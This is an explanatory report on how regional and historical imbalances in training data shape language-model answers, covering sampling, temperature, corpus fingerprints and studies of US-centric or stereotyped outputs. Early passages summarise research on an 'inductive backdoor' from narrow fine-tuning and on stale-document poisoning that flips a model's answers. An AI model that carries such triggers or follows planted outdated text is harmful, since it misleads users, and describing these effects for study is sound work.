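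Vocabulary and descriptions of people also become dated. Swaziland became Eswatini in 2018, but earlier books and news reports still use the former name. Older English texts call the Sámi "Lapps" and the Inuit "Eskimos", names that many Sámi and Inuit reject. These terms stay in the texts after usage changes, and a factual test may accept an answer that uses the old name. Phrases can also change meaning. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and later came to mean executing computer code.

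A model can learn to associate outdated words with an entire era. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, training it further on a small set of examples, to give outdated names for bird species. The model then gave answers suited to the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds, such as citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

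The examples taught the model nothing about telegraphs, so it must have learned to connect them with old bird names during its earlier training, probably because old bird names and old technology appear in similar texts. A single cue about era can therefore change a model's answers on many subjects at once.

The experiment does not show that a few Victorian books in a pretraining corpus would have this effect. Every fine-tuning example pushed the model in the same direction, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes old names with many modern ones. The experiment also does not measure how often old text affects the answer to an ordinary question.

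### When age and region cannot be separated

For some regions, the text online is mostly old, colonial or official. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents about one district, of which 900 are reports written by colonial officials before 1930 and 100 are recent pages by residents. The corpus is then 90% old and 90% official, and the same 900 documents account for both figures.

If a model trained on this corpus describes the residents as backward, neither count shows why. The description might reflect attitudes common in that period, or the perspective of officials writing about people they governed. Separating the two would require old documents by residents, such as petitions and local newspapers, or recent documents by officials, and these documents may exist only on paper.

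A historical corpus also depends on which texts were scanned. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish text from before 1918. More than 99% of its tokens come from the Internet Archive, and most of the scans come from a few institutions, so a model trained on it learns about the period mainly from what those institutions chose to scan.

Historical and regional bias can be hard to tell apart, even in a recent, factual answer. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a factory worker's blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre required action. The model relied on older, less protective American limits, although the European Union had set its own limit at 15 in February 2024. Either the age of the training text or its American slant could explain the answer. The team's news questions cannot separate these explanations either, because all eleven outlets that supplied the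 news are American or British.

### How far search corrects stale facts

Many chat models can now search the web before answering. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested how much this helps on 144 English questions about changing facts. Search raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 48.6% to 70.1% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%. Accuracy on everyday questions is probably higher, because the hardest test questions had been revised until leading models failed them. On the easiest of the three question sets, GPT-5.4 reached 85.7%.

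The two best systems failed mostly after they had found the right page, because other pages contradicted it. In a controlled version, GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.8% with only the correct evidence and 64.6% when it also saw outdated pages. Its score fell to 55.6% when it saw both outdated pages and pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. Many of the pages that answered a different question were newer than the correct one, so choosing the latest page gave the wrong answer.

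Outdated pages cause more errors when the search misses the current page. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models a single superseded document on questions they had already answered correctly. Without instructions to trust the document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. Dates alone helped little, but with a prompt stating when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model changed its answer correctly in all 50 test cases.

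Search also helps only if something triggers it. Some systems search when the model seems unsure, but Elbadry and colleagues found that standard measures of uncertainty and consistency were close to chance at detecting facts that had changed since the cutoff. A classifier that read the models' internal states did much better, so those states contained the relevant information even when the answer sounded confident. Outdated wording is even less likely to trigger a search, because a request for, for example, a short story set in southern Africa does not look like a question about current facts.

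## How does an imbalance in the corpus become an imbalance in generated text?

Imbalances of place and date reach generated text through training, which turns the counts in the corpus into probabilities, and sampling, which turns those probabilities into text. Training mostly preserves an imbalance, but common sampling settings can enlarge it.

### From counts to probabilities

Pretraining follows a principle called maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to make the whole corpus as probable as possible. Each token carries a penalty, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training lowers the average penalty. Suppose the words "She was born in" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "America" 72 times, "Britain" 20 times and "India" 8 times. The average penalty depends on the probabilities the model gives to the three countries:

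| America | Britain | India | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| 72% | 20% | 8% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.89 |

The training penalty is lowest when the model's predictions match the proportions in the corpus. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for evening out an imbalance or exaggerating it.

The match is approximate, because most prompts never occur word for word in the corpus and the model has to generalize from similar text. The match is probably worst for places with few pages. If a corpus has ten pages about weddings in Lesotho, the model's description of a Lesotho wedding will be based partly on weddings elsewhere.

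Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested how much the proportions matter in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* by training models from scratch on different corpora with the same settings. They compared each corpus's word frequencies with those of standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Almost every word in the tests appeared in every corpus, so the corpora differed mainly in how often they used each word. Across three corpora, the largest models scored higher on a test the more closely their corpus matched its word frequencies. This held for all eight tests compared.

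Because those corpora also differ in genre and quality, Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment within a single corpus, DCLM. They kept between 20% and 100% of its documents, choosing those whose words best matched seven tests, and trained every model on the same number of tokens. Scores on the seven tests rose with each stricter selection, while the average on four other tests showed no trend. The experiments show that word proportions affect a model's test scores even when hardly any vocabulary is missing, but they did not measure how models describe places.

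### Which place, and how texts describe it

A region can do badly in generated text because it rarely appears or because of what the text says when it does. A formula separates the two:

p(y|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) × p(y|x, r)

Here x is the prompt, y is something that may appear in the answer, and the sum runs over all regions r. The first factor, p(r|x), is the probability that an answer to this prompt is about region r. The second, p(y|x, r), is the probability that y appears if the answer is about that region. The formula is a standard rule of probability. It holds for any model, whether or not the model contains a list of regions, provided each answer is about exactly one region.

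Suppose a model asked for short stories sets 72% of them in America, 20% in Britain and 8% in India. Poverty appears in 5% of the American and British stories and in 40% of the Indian ones. The share of all stories that mention poverty is 0.72 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.40, or 7.8%. That average looks unremarkable, but a reader who asks for stories set in India will find poverty in two out of every five.

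Suppose the developers triple India's share to 24% by adding more pages of the same kind. Poverty still appears in 40% of the Indian stories, but there are now three times as many of these stories. Adding text about a region can therefore correct how often the region appears without changing how it is described, and can even spread a stereotype further.

Naming a place in the prompt has a similar effect, because it determines the first factor but doesn't affect the second. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave much more local answers when the prompt stated the culture, but those answers were also less varied and tended towards stereotypes.

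### Clues in the prompt

A prompt that names no country can still contain clues to one. By Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies a region's share by how common the clue is in text about that region, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose 10% of American texts and 90% of British and Indian texts use British spelling. The word "colour" in a prompt would then change the American, British and Indian shares from 72, 20 and 8% to about 22, 56 and 22%.

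British and Indian spelling are the same in this example, so Britain remains two and a half times as likely as India. But if "Priya" were a hundred times as common in Indian texts as in the other texts, adding a character called Priya to the same prompt would raise India's share to about 97%.

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil et al., 2024) tested whether spelling and vocabulary changed the answers of seven models of the time, including GPT-4. One question was "What color is a football?", to which an American might expect "brown" and a British person "black and white". Each of the 1,650 questions had two versions that differed only in words such as "color" and "colour" or "metro" and "tube". All seven models gave significantly different answers to the two versions, but the differences were modest, with an average similarity between 0.83 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means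 identical. Some of the difference may arise because swapping words can slightly change a question's meaning.

Names have a similar effect. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that models made strong assumptions about users' cultures from their names. A chatbot can get a user's name from a memory feature or an attached CV, even if the user doesn't type it in the conversation. These assumptions can be wrong, because many people have names from a culture they do not live in.

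The language of the prompt is another clue, as the earlier comparison of legal questions in Mandarin and English showed. But Veselovsky and colleagues found that models often gave answers centred on English-speaking cultures even when writing in other languages.

### What sampling settings do to a minority

If a program samples at a temperature of 1 and excludes no tokens, the proportions in the generated texts will on average match the model's probabilities. Most other settings change those proportions.

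At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.7, probabilities of 72, 20 and 8% become about 83, 13 and 4%. America goes from 9 times as likely as India to about 23 times as likely.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens. The common version, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and large when the probability is spread out, and that programs usually apply the temperature before truncating. If p is 90%, America and Britain together reach 92%, so the sampler drops India.

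| Setting | America | Britain | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| Top-p of 90% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p of 90% | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Always the most likely token | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These settings are ordinary. According to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), default temperatures typically fall between 0.6 and 1.0, although Mistral, a French developer, suggests 0.15 for some of its models. At 0.15, Britain would appear in about one in 5,000 stories and India in about one in 2 million.

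### When many tokens share the choice

The table covers the case where one token decides the country. Samplers work on tokens, so the result can change if a country's probability is divided among several tokens.

Suppose a prompt calls for the name of a city, and 36 American and ten British cities each have a probability of 2%, while Singapore has 8%. The countries' shares are again 72, 20 and 8%, but Singapore is now the most likely single token. A temperature of 0.7 would raise its share from 8% to about 14%.

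The opposite can also happen. Suppose a story opens with a character's first name, and India's 8% is split among eighty names at 0.1% each, while the American and British names have 2% each. A temperature of 0.7 would cut the Indian names to about 2% of stories, a larger fall than in the one-token example. A top-p of 90% would remove all eighty, although about 8% of stories should have had one.

The model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, so the first name in a story affects everything after it. Words such as "sari" and "monsoon" are more likely after "Priya" than after "Emily". The model therefore writes some stories that are American throughout and others that are Indian throughout, rather than stories that are each 72% American. An early token often determines which kind it writes.

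The details of a story can also suggest a country before any character is named. A yellow school bus and a driveway in the opening lines make an American name more likely in the next line. A sampler that favours the most likely token at each step can therefore determine the country through a series of small choices, none of them explicitly about the country.

The best demonstration concerns gender in diffusion language models, an unusual type of model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) asked two such models for stories about people in 60 occupations, and compared the main characters' genders with the probabilities the models gave each gender before writing anything. The first gendered word almost always determined the character's gender for the rest of the story.

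In one test, researchers took partly written stories from prompts where the model had given men and women nearly equal chances. One sampler had started some of the stories by filling in the highest-confidence predictions first, and another had started the rest by filling blanks in random order. The researchers then filled the remaining blanks in every story in random order. Men were the main characters in 69% of the stories started by the confidence-based sampler and 49% of those started in random order, so the words written before the first pronoun had already shifted the outcome.

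The default sampler of LLaDA, one of the two models, has the further effect of favoring more probable tokens. It proposes a token for every blank, keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities and discards the others. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, the sampler is more likely to keep a proposed "he" than a proposed "she". Che and colleagues estimate that this reduces a 40% chance to 22%. Because of the two effects together, LLaDA wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories about managers, although it gave one a probability of 66%.

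Chatbots that write from left to right do not have this particular problem. Che and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, which writes this way. When it always chose its most likely token, the share of women among main characters rose only from 78.6% to 81.7%. The results for individual prompts may have changed much more than this average, because this setting gives the same story every time for the same prompt. If a model gave a nurse a 90% chance of being a woman and a plumber a 90% chance of being a man, every nurse would become a woman and every plumber a man. With equal numbers of nurses and plumbers, the overall share of women would not change.

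### Experiments on temperature and bias

In experiments, a higher temperature often does not reduce bias, although the arithmetic suggests it should. One reason is that "bias" means different things in different tests.

If the bias is a preference for one option, a higher temperature reduces it, though often only slightly. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tested models as video game characters, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by about 5% at most. *B-score* (2025) found that GPT-4o still favoured the digit 7 when its temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. This is expected if the model is nearly certain. When one of two answers has a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers that probability only to about 99%.

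When bias is measured as the rate of objectionable answers, a higher temperature or a wider top-p can make it worse by making unlikely answers more probable. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models agreed with biased statements about Nepali society. Average agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.41 as top-p widened from 30% to 85%, while bias in the models' free-text completions stayed about the same.

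The gap in how a model describes two groups can shrink because its descriptions of both become more negative. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) counted sentences generated by GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that described people negatively. Raising GPT-2's temperature increased the share from 26.6% to 32.9% for men and from 15.6% to 28.1% for women. The gap fell from 11 points to about 5 because the share rose more for women. In other cases, changing a decoding setting reversed which group the model favoured. For example, GPT-2 switched between favouring Christians over Muslims and the reverse at a top-p of about 65%.

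Several tests found no general relationship between temperature and bias. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), the rate of biased code from Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 51% to 43% as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, but the rate for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, hardly changed. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the relationship differed between models and did not always run in one direction. *DIF* (2025) found mostly noise, but it asked each question three times and kept the most common answer, which made an effect harder to find because it cancels some of the variety that a higher temperature adds.

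Post-training seems to explain part of the disagreement, since it can concentrate so much probability on one answer that changing the temperature has little effect. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories from several versions of the open OLMo model at five temperatures and four top-p settings. Top-p had no consistent effect on how alike the stories were. Temperature considerably affected only the version trained on example answers, whose self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9 between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. Similarly, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gave the Phi-3 model descriptions of people and had it answer opinion questions as those people would. Its answers varied too little even at high temperatures.

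Changing the language a model reasons in can do more to vary its output than changing how it samples. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the language in which models reasoned before they answered. Mixing languages at a temperature of 1.0 produced about as much variety as using English alone at 2.0. In the formula, switching languages may change the underlying probabilities, while temperature only makes the existing ones more or less even.

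The effects of sampling settings are also hard to recognize in a single text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that correctly identified which of five chatbots had written a response 97.1% of the time. But the same kind of classifier could identify which of two sampling methods had produced a response from Llama 3.1 8B at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With five temperatures to choose from, it was right 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

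### Fingerprints that survive training

Unlike these experiments, Mansour and Heckel's work traced a property of a corpus into a model's text. They traced fingerprints, the patterns that identify where a text came from.

A small language model, with 160 million parameters, was trained on labelled passages from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which all come from Common Crawl and are filtered by similar rules. It identified the right corpus for 74.8% of new passages, compared with 33.3% for guessing. People do much worse at this kind of task. In the earlier two-way test, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 88% for the classifier.

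The fingerprint includes formatting, vocabulary and topics. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and other formatting from C4 and FineWeb, classification accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. A simpler classifier that used only word counts still scored 63%. Passages rewritten by a language model also remained recognizable, with accuracy between 66% and 83% depending on how freely the model rewrote them. Corpora filtered with a quality classifier also contained much less advertising.

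The researchers then tested whether these patterns carry over into generated text. They took three base models, each trained by a different team on a single corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu), and generated 8,192 texts from each, using a single token as the prompt. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched the generated texts to the right corpus 89.15% of the time, nearly as often as it did for original passages (89.76%). Both figures are higher than 74.8% because these three corpora are easier to tell apart. DCLM-Baseline, for example, has unusual line breaks.

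A further experiment by Mansour and Heckel comes closest to testing the first factor in the formula, with sources in place of regions. They used two models whose developers had published each source's share of the training text. One model had trained on four sources (books, computer code, Common Crawl and Wikipedia), and the other on seven. They gave the models a single random token, collected 2,048 texts from each, and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source.

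The counts roughly matched the published shares. The main error was in dividing texts between Common Crawl and C4, which is part of Common Crawl. One model had trained on only four of the seven sources. When the researchers let the classifier choose among all seven for that model's texts, it assigned almost none to two of the missing sources, academic papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With almost nothing in the prompt to favour one source, the models produced text resembling each source in roughly the proportions found in their training text.

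These were base models given nearly empty prompts. A chatbot's answers may not have the same proportions, because real requests give the model more context and post-training has changed its probabilities.

### Models trained on the same data

A model's text can have a recognizable style, or fingerprint, for reasons other than its training data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) studied how much of this fingerprint remains when models are trained on the same data. They first trained a classifier on text from six public base models of similar size. It identified the right model 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Those models differed in design and training methods as well as training text.

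The researchers then trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, changing one thing at a time. Guessing at random among three models would be correct 33.3% of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Classifier's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) | 49.4% |
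| Random seed (starting values and order of the text) | 46.1% |
| Starting values only | 39.9% |

Chance differences in training therefore make models distinguishable too. Models trained on the same text in a different order could be told apart, and even three models that differed only in their starting values were slightly distinguishable. In longer runs of up to a trillion tokens, these differences shrank as the models received more of the same text. Most of the public models in the first test had trained on more than a trillion tokens, so much of the 85% result probably does come from differences in data.

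A classifier trained on the outputs of two models may tell them apart even if their corpora don't differ, because a random seed might make a model distinctive. This is much less of a problem for Mansour and Heckel's result, because they trained their classifier on the corpora and gave it no examples of the models' writing. It therefore could not have learned a model's accidental habits, and there is no reason why a random seed would make a model's text resemble the particular corpus it trained on.

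Random seeds also matter when tracing a bias to a change in the corpus. If a developer trains one model with extra African news and one without it, a small difference between them may come from the order of the training text rather than the added news. Training several models on each version with different seeds would show how large these chance differences are.

### Why a fingerprint is not a social bias

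The surviving fingerprints show that a corpus's statistics can pass through pretraining almost intact, so it is plausible that regional proportions do too. The fingerprints are not evidence of social bias, because a classifier can recognize them without comparing the text to any standard, and it scores equally well whether it relies on line breaks or on insults.

A low score would not rule out bias either, because the classifier detects only differences between corpora. The seven web corpora that Mansour and Heckel compared were all English text from Common Crawl. If they all had too few pages about Central Asia to the same degree, that gap would not help the classifier tell them apart.

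Mansour and Heckel emphasize that classification is limited when two corpora contain the same sources in different proportions, as is often the case with a regional imbalance. Suppose Indian pages make up 8% of one corpus and 4% of another, and the two are otherwise alike. A classifier that recognized every Indian page would still name the right corpus for only 52% of passages, because most passages are about equally common in both. Counting over many texts can still reveal the difference. If a model trained on each corpus copied its proportions, 2,000 texts from each model would include about 160 Indian texts in one set and 80 in the other.

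## What do regional biases look like in ordinary answers, and why do readers miss them?

Most chatbot users ask about things like taxes, cities and phone numbers, or request a story, rather than sending nearly empty prompts like the ones Mansour and Heckel used. Regional bias can affect which country's rules the model applies, or which characters it puts in charge. Most of these answers look fine individually, and the pattern appears only when researchers collect hundreds or thousands of them.

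### The wrong country's rules

When asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model answered "911". That is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. *Location Not Found* measures how often such guesses favour the United States, using 44 questions whose answers vary by country. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied the correct answers for 49 locales. The researchers put each question to 32 models without naming a country.

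The language of a question narrows down which country it is about, but often doesn't identify a single one. French is official in 29 countries by the paper's count (27 by the count cited earlier), so a question in French about when the tax year begins has several right answers.

In the 11 languages other than English, 26% of the correct local answers were the same as the American answer. For example, the paper gives the drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. A model with no bias towards the United States would therefore include the American answer in about 26% of its responses, but the models included it in 50% on average. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

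Many of the responses behind that 50% would not mislead anyone:

| What the response did | Example | Average share of responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added the American answer to a correct local one | A Korean question about "my international phone code" got a list with +82 for Korea and +1 for the United States | 17.5% |
| Chose the local answer that matches the American one | "911" in reply to the Spanish question | 8.7% |
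| Gave only the American answer, which was wrong locally | A French question about when "the constitution" was signed got the date of the American one | 6.5% |
| Used the United States as a point of comparison | An answer about Spanish verb forms also explained English ones | 1.4% |

The remaining responses gave an American answer that was also the local one. So the models clearly leaned towards the United States, but only about one response in fifteen replaced every local answer with an American one.

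Models are more likely to assume one country's rules when asked for a single answer. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* tested models with bare topics such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". Without further instructions, the four American models based 29% of their English answers on American rules, and nearly all the rest either compared countries or stayed general. When the models were told to give only one answer, the American share rose to 70%. Across all seven models, that instruction led to American rules in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of answers to Mandarin prompts. A user who asks for a short answer may therefore miss the comparison that would have shown that the rules vary.

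These prompts deliberately left out the country, so they don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) started from 3,077 English questions that people had put to chatbots. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 3.1, and used an LLM judge to flag answers that assumed an American setting when nothing in the question suggested one. The judge flagged about 9% of answers without web search and 13% with it, although search significantly reduced the rate for Gemini.

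Both figures are rough. In a check against human labels covering all the study's criteria, the judge missed a quarter of the failures people had marked. Also, some of the people asking were probably American, so the assumption was correct for them.

### Which facts about a city

A description can be accurate and still follow a regional pattern in what it covers. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) examines descriptions of 50 cities by PaLM, a Google model from 2022, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used five prompts for each city and collected ten answers to each prompt. Three raters marked which themes appeared in each of the 2,500 descriptions.

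Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were Western, while nine of the ten lowest were in Africa or Asia. The pattern reversed for the economy, with seven of the top ten in Africa or Asia. Raters found culture in 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities, barely more often than the prompts requested it, since one of the five prompts asked for "a few paragraphs about the culture" of the city.

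One sample text calls Nigeria's "capital and largest city" the country's commercial nerve center. Lagos is the largest city, but it stopped being the capital in 1991. The raters marked themes, not accuracy, so this error didn't affect the scores.

Qadri and colleagues also asked PaLM 2, the next version, for travel advice, with prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" None of the 280 responses named a city in Central, East or West Africa, Central Asia or the Caribbean. Every recommendation in Northern Europe was London, and 94% of those in Western Europe were Paris.

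Newer models also have a regional default when they describe cities. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 3,000 street photographs from around the world. The models described each photograph once with no stated viewpoint and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. On average, the descriptions with no stated viewpoint were about 23% closer in meaning to the European and North American versions than to the others. All three models showed this pattern.

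### Who gets which role in a story

A model writing fiction can make up everything the prompt leaves open, including where the characters come from. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500,000 very short stories about Americans, written by five older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Half came from neutral prompts, such as one about two American partners on a date, and half from prompts that gave one character power over another, such as one about an American doctor treating a patient.

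In the stories with unequal characters, 8,919 foreign nationalities belonged to the weaker character and 145 to the stronger one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. But the prompts had already made the stronger character American and left only the weaker character's nationality open, although a story could still describe an American doctor as Mexican-American. Much of the ratio may therefore come from the prompts.

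Comparing foreign countries with one another avoids this problem, because the same roles were open to all of them. Nguyen and colleagues grouped countries by the roles their characters played:

- For India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine, 59% of the characters were new employees whom an American software developer mentored.
- For Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru and Syria, 58% were patients of an American doctor. In one story, an American cardiologist saves a girl in a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala.
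- For 14 countries including France, Germany, Japan and Brazil, 77% appeared in stories about friendship or romance. Their most common role, a friend who learns a skill from an American, accounted for only about 20%.

A French character could therefore be many things, while a Guatemalan one was usually ill.

To test whether this depends on the main character being American, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Nano write another 292,500 stories, with the stronger character coming from each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 stories gave another character a different nationality, always in the weaker role. The model added a foreigner who needs help far more often when the stronger character was American, in 21 of 1,500 stories (1.4%), compared with about 0.05% of stories for all other countries combined.

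It may also have become less common in newer models. Nguyen and colleagues compare the 1.4% with 1.8% in the older stories and conclude that the change of model made little difference. But they calculated the 1.8% from all 500,000 stories, including the neutral ones. Among stories with unequal characters, the older rate was about 3.6%.

The wording of the new stories still differed by region, even though the prompts included the same school scenarios for every country. Phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" were typical of stories about the Global Majority, which the study defines as the 135 members of a United Nations group of developing countries. Stories about other countries typically used phrases such as "final exam" and "star student". None of these phrases is insulting in itself.

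### Stereotypes in debates

Most tests of stereotypes use closed questions, such as multiple choice. Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata argue in *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) that these tests miss biases that emerge when models write freely. Their test, DebateBias-8K, contains 8,400 prompts in seven languages, each asking for two experts to debate women's rights, terrorism, religion or economic development. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, together wrote 100,800 debates.

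In the English debates about terrorism, models cast Arabs as the group opposed to peace between 89% and 99.5% of the time. In the English debates about development, GPT-4o cast Africans as the backward group 58% of the time.

However, the prompt required a stereotype, because the model had to choose a "modern group" and a "stereotyped group" from a list of five: Western, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans. A model could use information about which groups people stereotype to complete this task, yet never produce such stereotypes unprompted. The task also included a closed choice among the five labels before the free writing. Saeed and colleagues did not run a version with closed questions, so their results cannot show that debates reveal more bias than closed questions do.

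The differences between languages are more informative because the task stayed the same. In debates about women's rights, Llama 3 gave Indians the stereotyped role 13% of the time in English and 71% in Hindi. In debates about terrorism, GPT-4o made Africans the modern group 3% of the time in English and 65% in Swahili. GPT-4 translated the prompts, so some of the difference may come from the translations. Even so, a team that checked only the English debates would know little about what Hindi and Swahili speakers receive.

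### When the model knows where the user is

Col and Chan found that models given a user's location often mentioned it even when it was irrelevant to the question. For example, when a Llama model was asked for a sentence with two particular vowel sounds and told that the user was in Kyrgyzstan, it wrote about residents of Bishkek and a nearby rug market.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the user's country in 3.8% of answers when the location was in the system prompt (the hidden instructions a service sends along with a user's message) and in 16.0% when it was in a short profile above the message. All five models mentioned the user's country more often than average for users in Oceania and less often for users in Asia, but the study doesn't establish why.

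Even when Col and Chan gave the user's location as "Unknown", the Llama model's rate of references to the location rose from 0.04% to between 0.5% and 2.9%. It sometimes treated the word as a place, with phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". These figures count only explicit references, so a story set on a beach because the user lived in Fiji wouldn't count unless it named the country.

### Why readers miss the pattern

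None of these studies tested whether readers notice. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* states that it did not measure whether users notice, trust or act on answers for the wrong country. The reasons below are therefore inferences from the answers. Some failures would be hard to miss, such as when a French speaker asks about the constitution and gets an American date.

Most of the answers are plausible, and many are true. "911" is the right number in many places, London has excellent museums, and some software companies do hire new staff from India. Even the less favourable descriptions sound pleasant. Zhao and colleagues found that descriptions of West African streets averaged about 0.80 on a sentiment scale where higher means more positive. That was among the lowest averages of any region, but volunteers' descriptions of places in Britain and Ireland averaged only 0.39.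 A reader who gets a cheerful paragraph about a street in Dakar has no reason to suspect that a similar street in Denmark would get a slightly more cheerful one.

Readers also see one answer and have nothing to compare it with. A teacher who asks for a story about a doctor may get one with a Guatemalan patient, which is unremarkable on its own. The teacher would have to read many stories about each nationality to notice that Guatemalans are usually patients and French people usually friends, and few people have a reason to request that many. Comparison is even harder when the answer depends on who is asking. Somebody in Kiribati never sees the answers that a Norwegian gets, and may not know that the service passed on their location. Kerche and colleagues needed millions of paired comparisons to map ChatGPT's preferences between places, and they describe such biases as largely invisible to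 users.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because they leave nothing in the text to question. A traveller who likes art and gets a recommendation for Paris has received good advice, but nothing in the answer shows that the model would almost never suggest Dakar or Kinshasa.

The people who could spot a problem in an answer are often not the ones reading it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* cites a 2026 news report about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI advice that applied American tax rules to Canadian clients. The accountants knew the rules well enough to recognize the mistake, but the clients had asked the AI because they didn't know them. A cardiologist in Guatemala City might object to the story about the makeshift clinic, but its reader is more likely to be the American who asked for it. The 11 paid raters who assessed the city descriptions were all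 recruited in India, and Qadri and colleagues warn that raters may also lack the local knowledge to judge places so different from one another.

### When the differences are justified

Regional differences in answers may be justified, because places differ and it is useful to adapt an answer to its reader. For example, Lagos is a commercial centre, and a Canadian who asks about tax wants Canadian rules. Whether a difference is justified depends on which of the four standards applies: the corpus, the world's population, the facts or the user's locale.

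Under the facts standard, the defence works for individual statements but not always for the choice of what to include. Lagos has ports and banks, but it also has a large film industry and well-known musicians, so the facts alone don't explain why a description would cover only business. The defence succeeds only if a difference between two descriptions matches a difference between the two places.

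Zhao and colleagues came close to testing this. The models generally described streets in richer regions more positively, with exceptions such as the Pacific islands and Central Africa, which both ranked in the top ten of 20 regions. When the researchers adjusted the scores for the type of street in each photograph, West Africa's average rose from 0.80 to 0.85 and Central Asia's from 0.80 to 0.84, but the overall regional pattern remained. Visible differences between streets therefore explain part of the gap. Details that the broad street types did not capture, such as litter or the weather, could explain some of the rest, so the test doesn't completely rule out the defence.

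A country that is underrepresented when all countries are weighted equally can be overrepresented by the population standard. *Location Not Found* reports that models underrepresent Honduras and Bolivia in Spanish answers, and Haiti and Mali in French ones. Its baseline gives equal weight to every country that shares a language, so Honduras should appear as often as Mexico, even though Mexico has far more speakers. On the paper's scale, where 1 means an equal share, a country with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher. Small countries therefore get more than their share when representation is measured per speaker.

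The same standard partly justifies guessing a country from the language. Most Mandarin speakers live in China, so applying Chinese rules to a question in Mandarin will be right more often than any other guess, though it will still be wrong for Mandarin speakers who live elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't support giving an American answer to a question in Korean.

"Typical" is a harder case because it's unclear what to count. *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (2026) points out that a request for a "typical city" mixes up several things, including which cities are familiar and what kind of development people consider desirable. An answer modelled on Chicago may be right for an American who wants a familiar setting for a story, but it fails if the user meant the kind of city where most people live.

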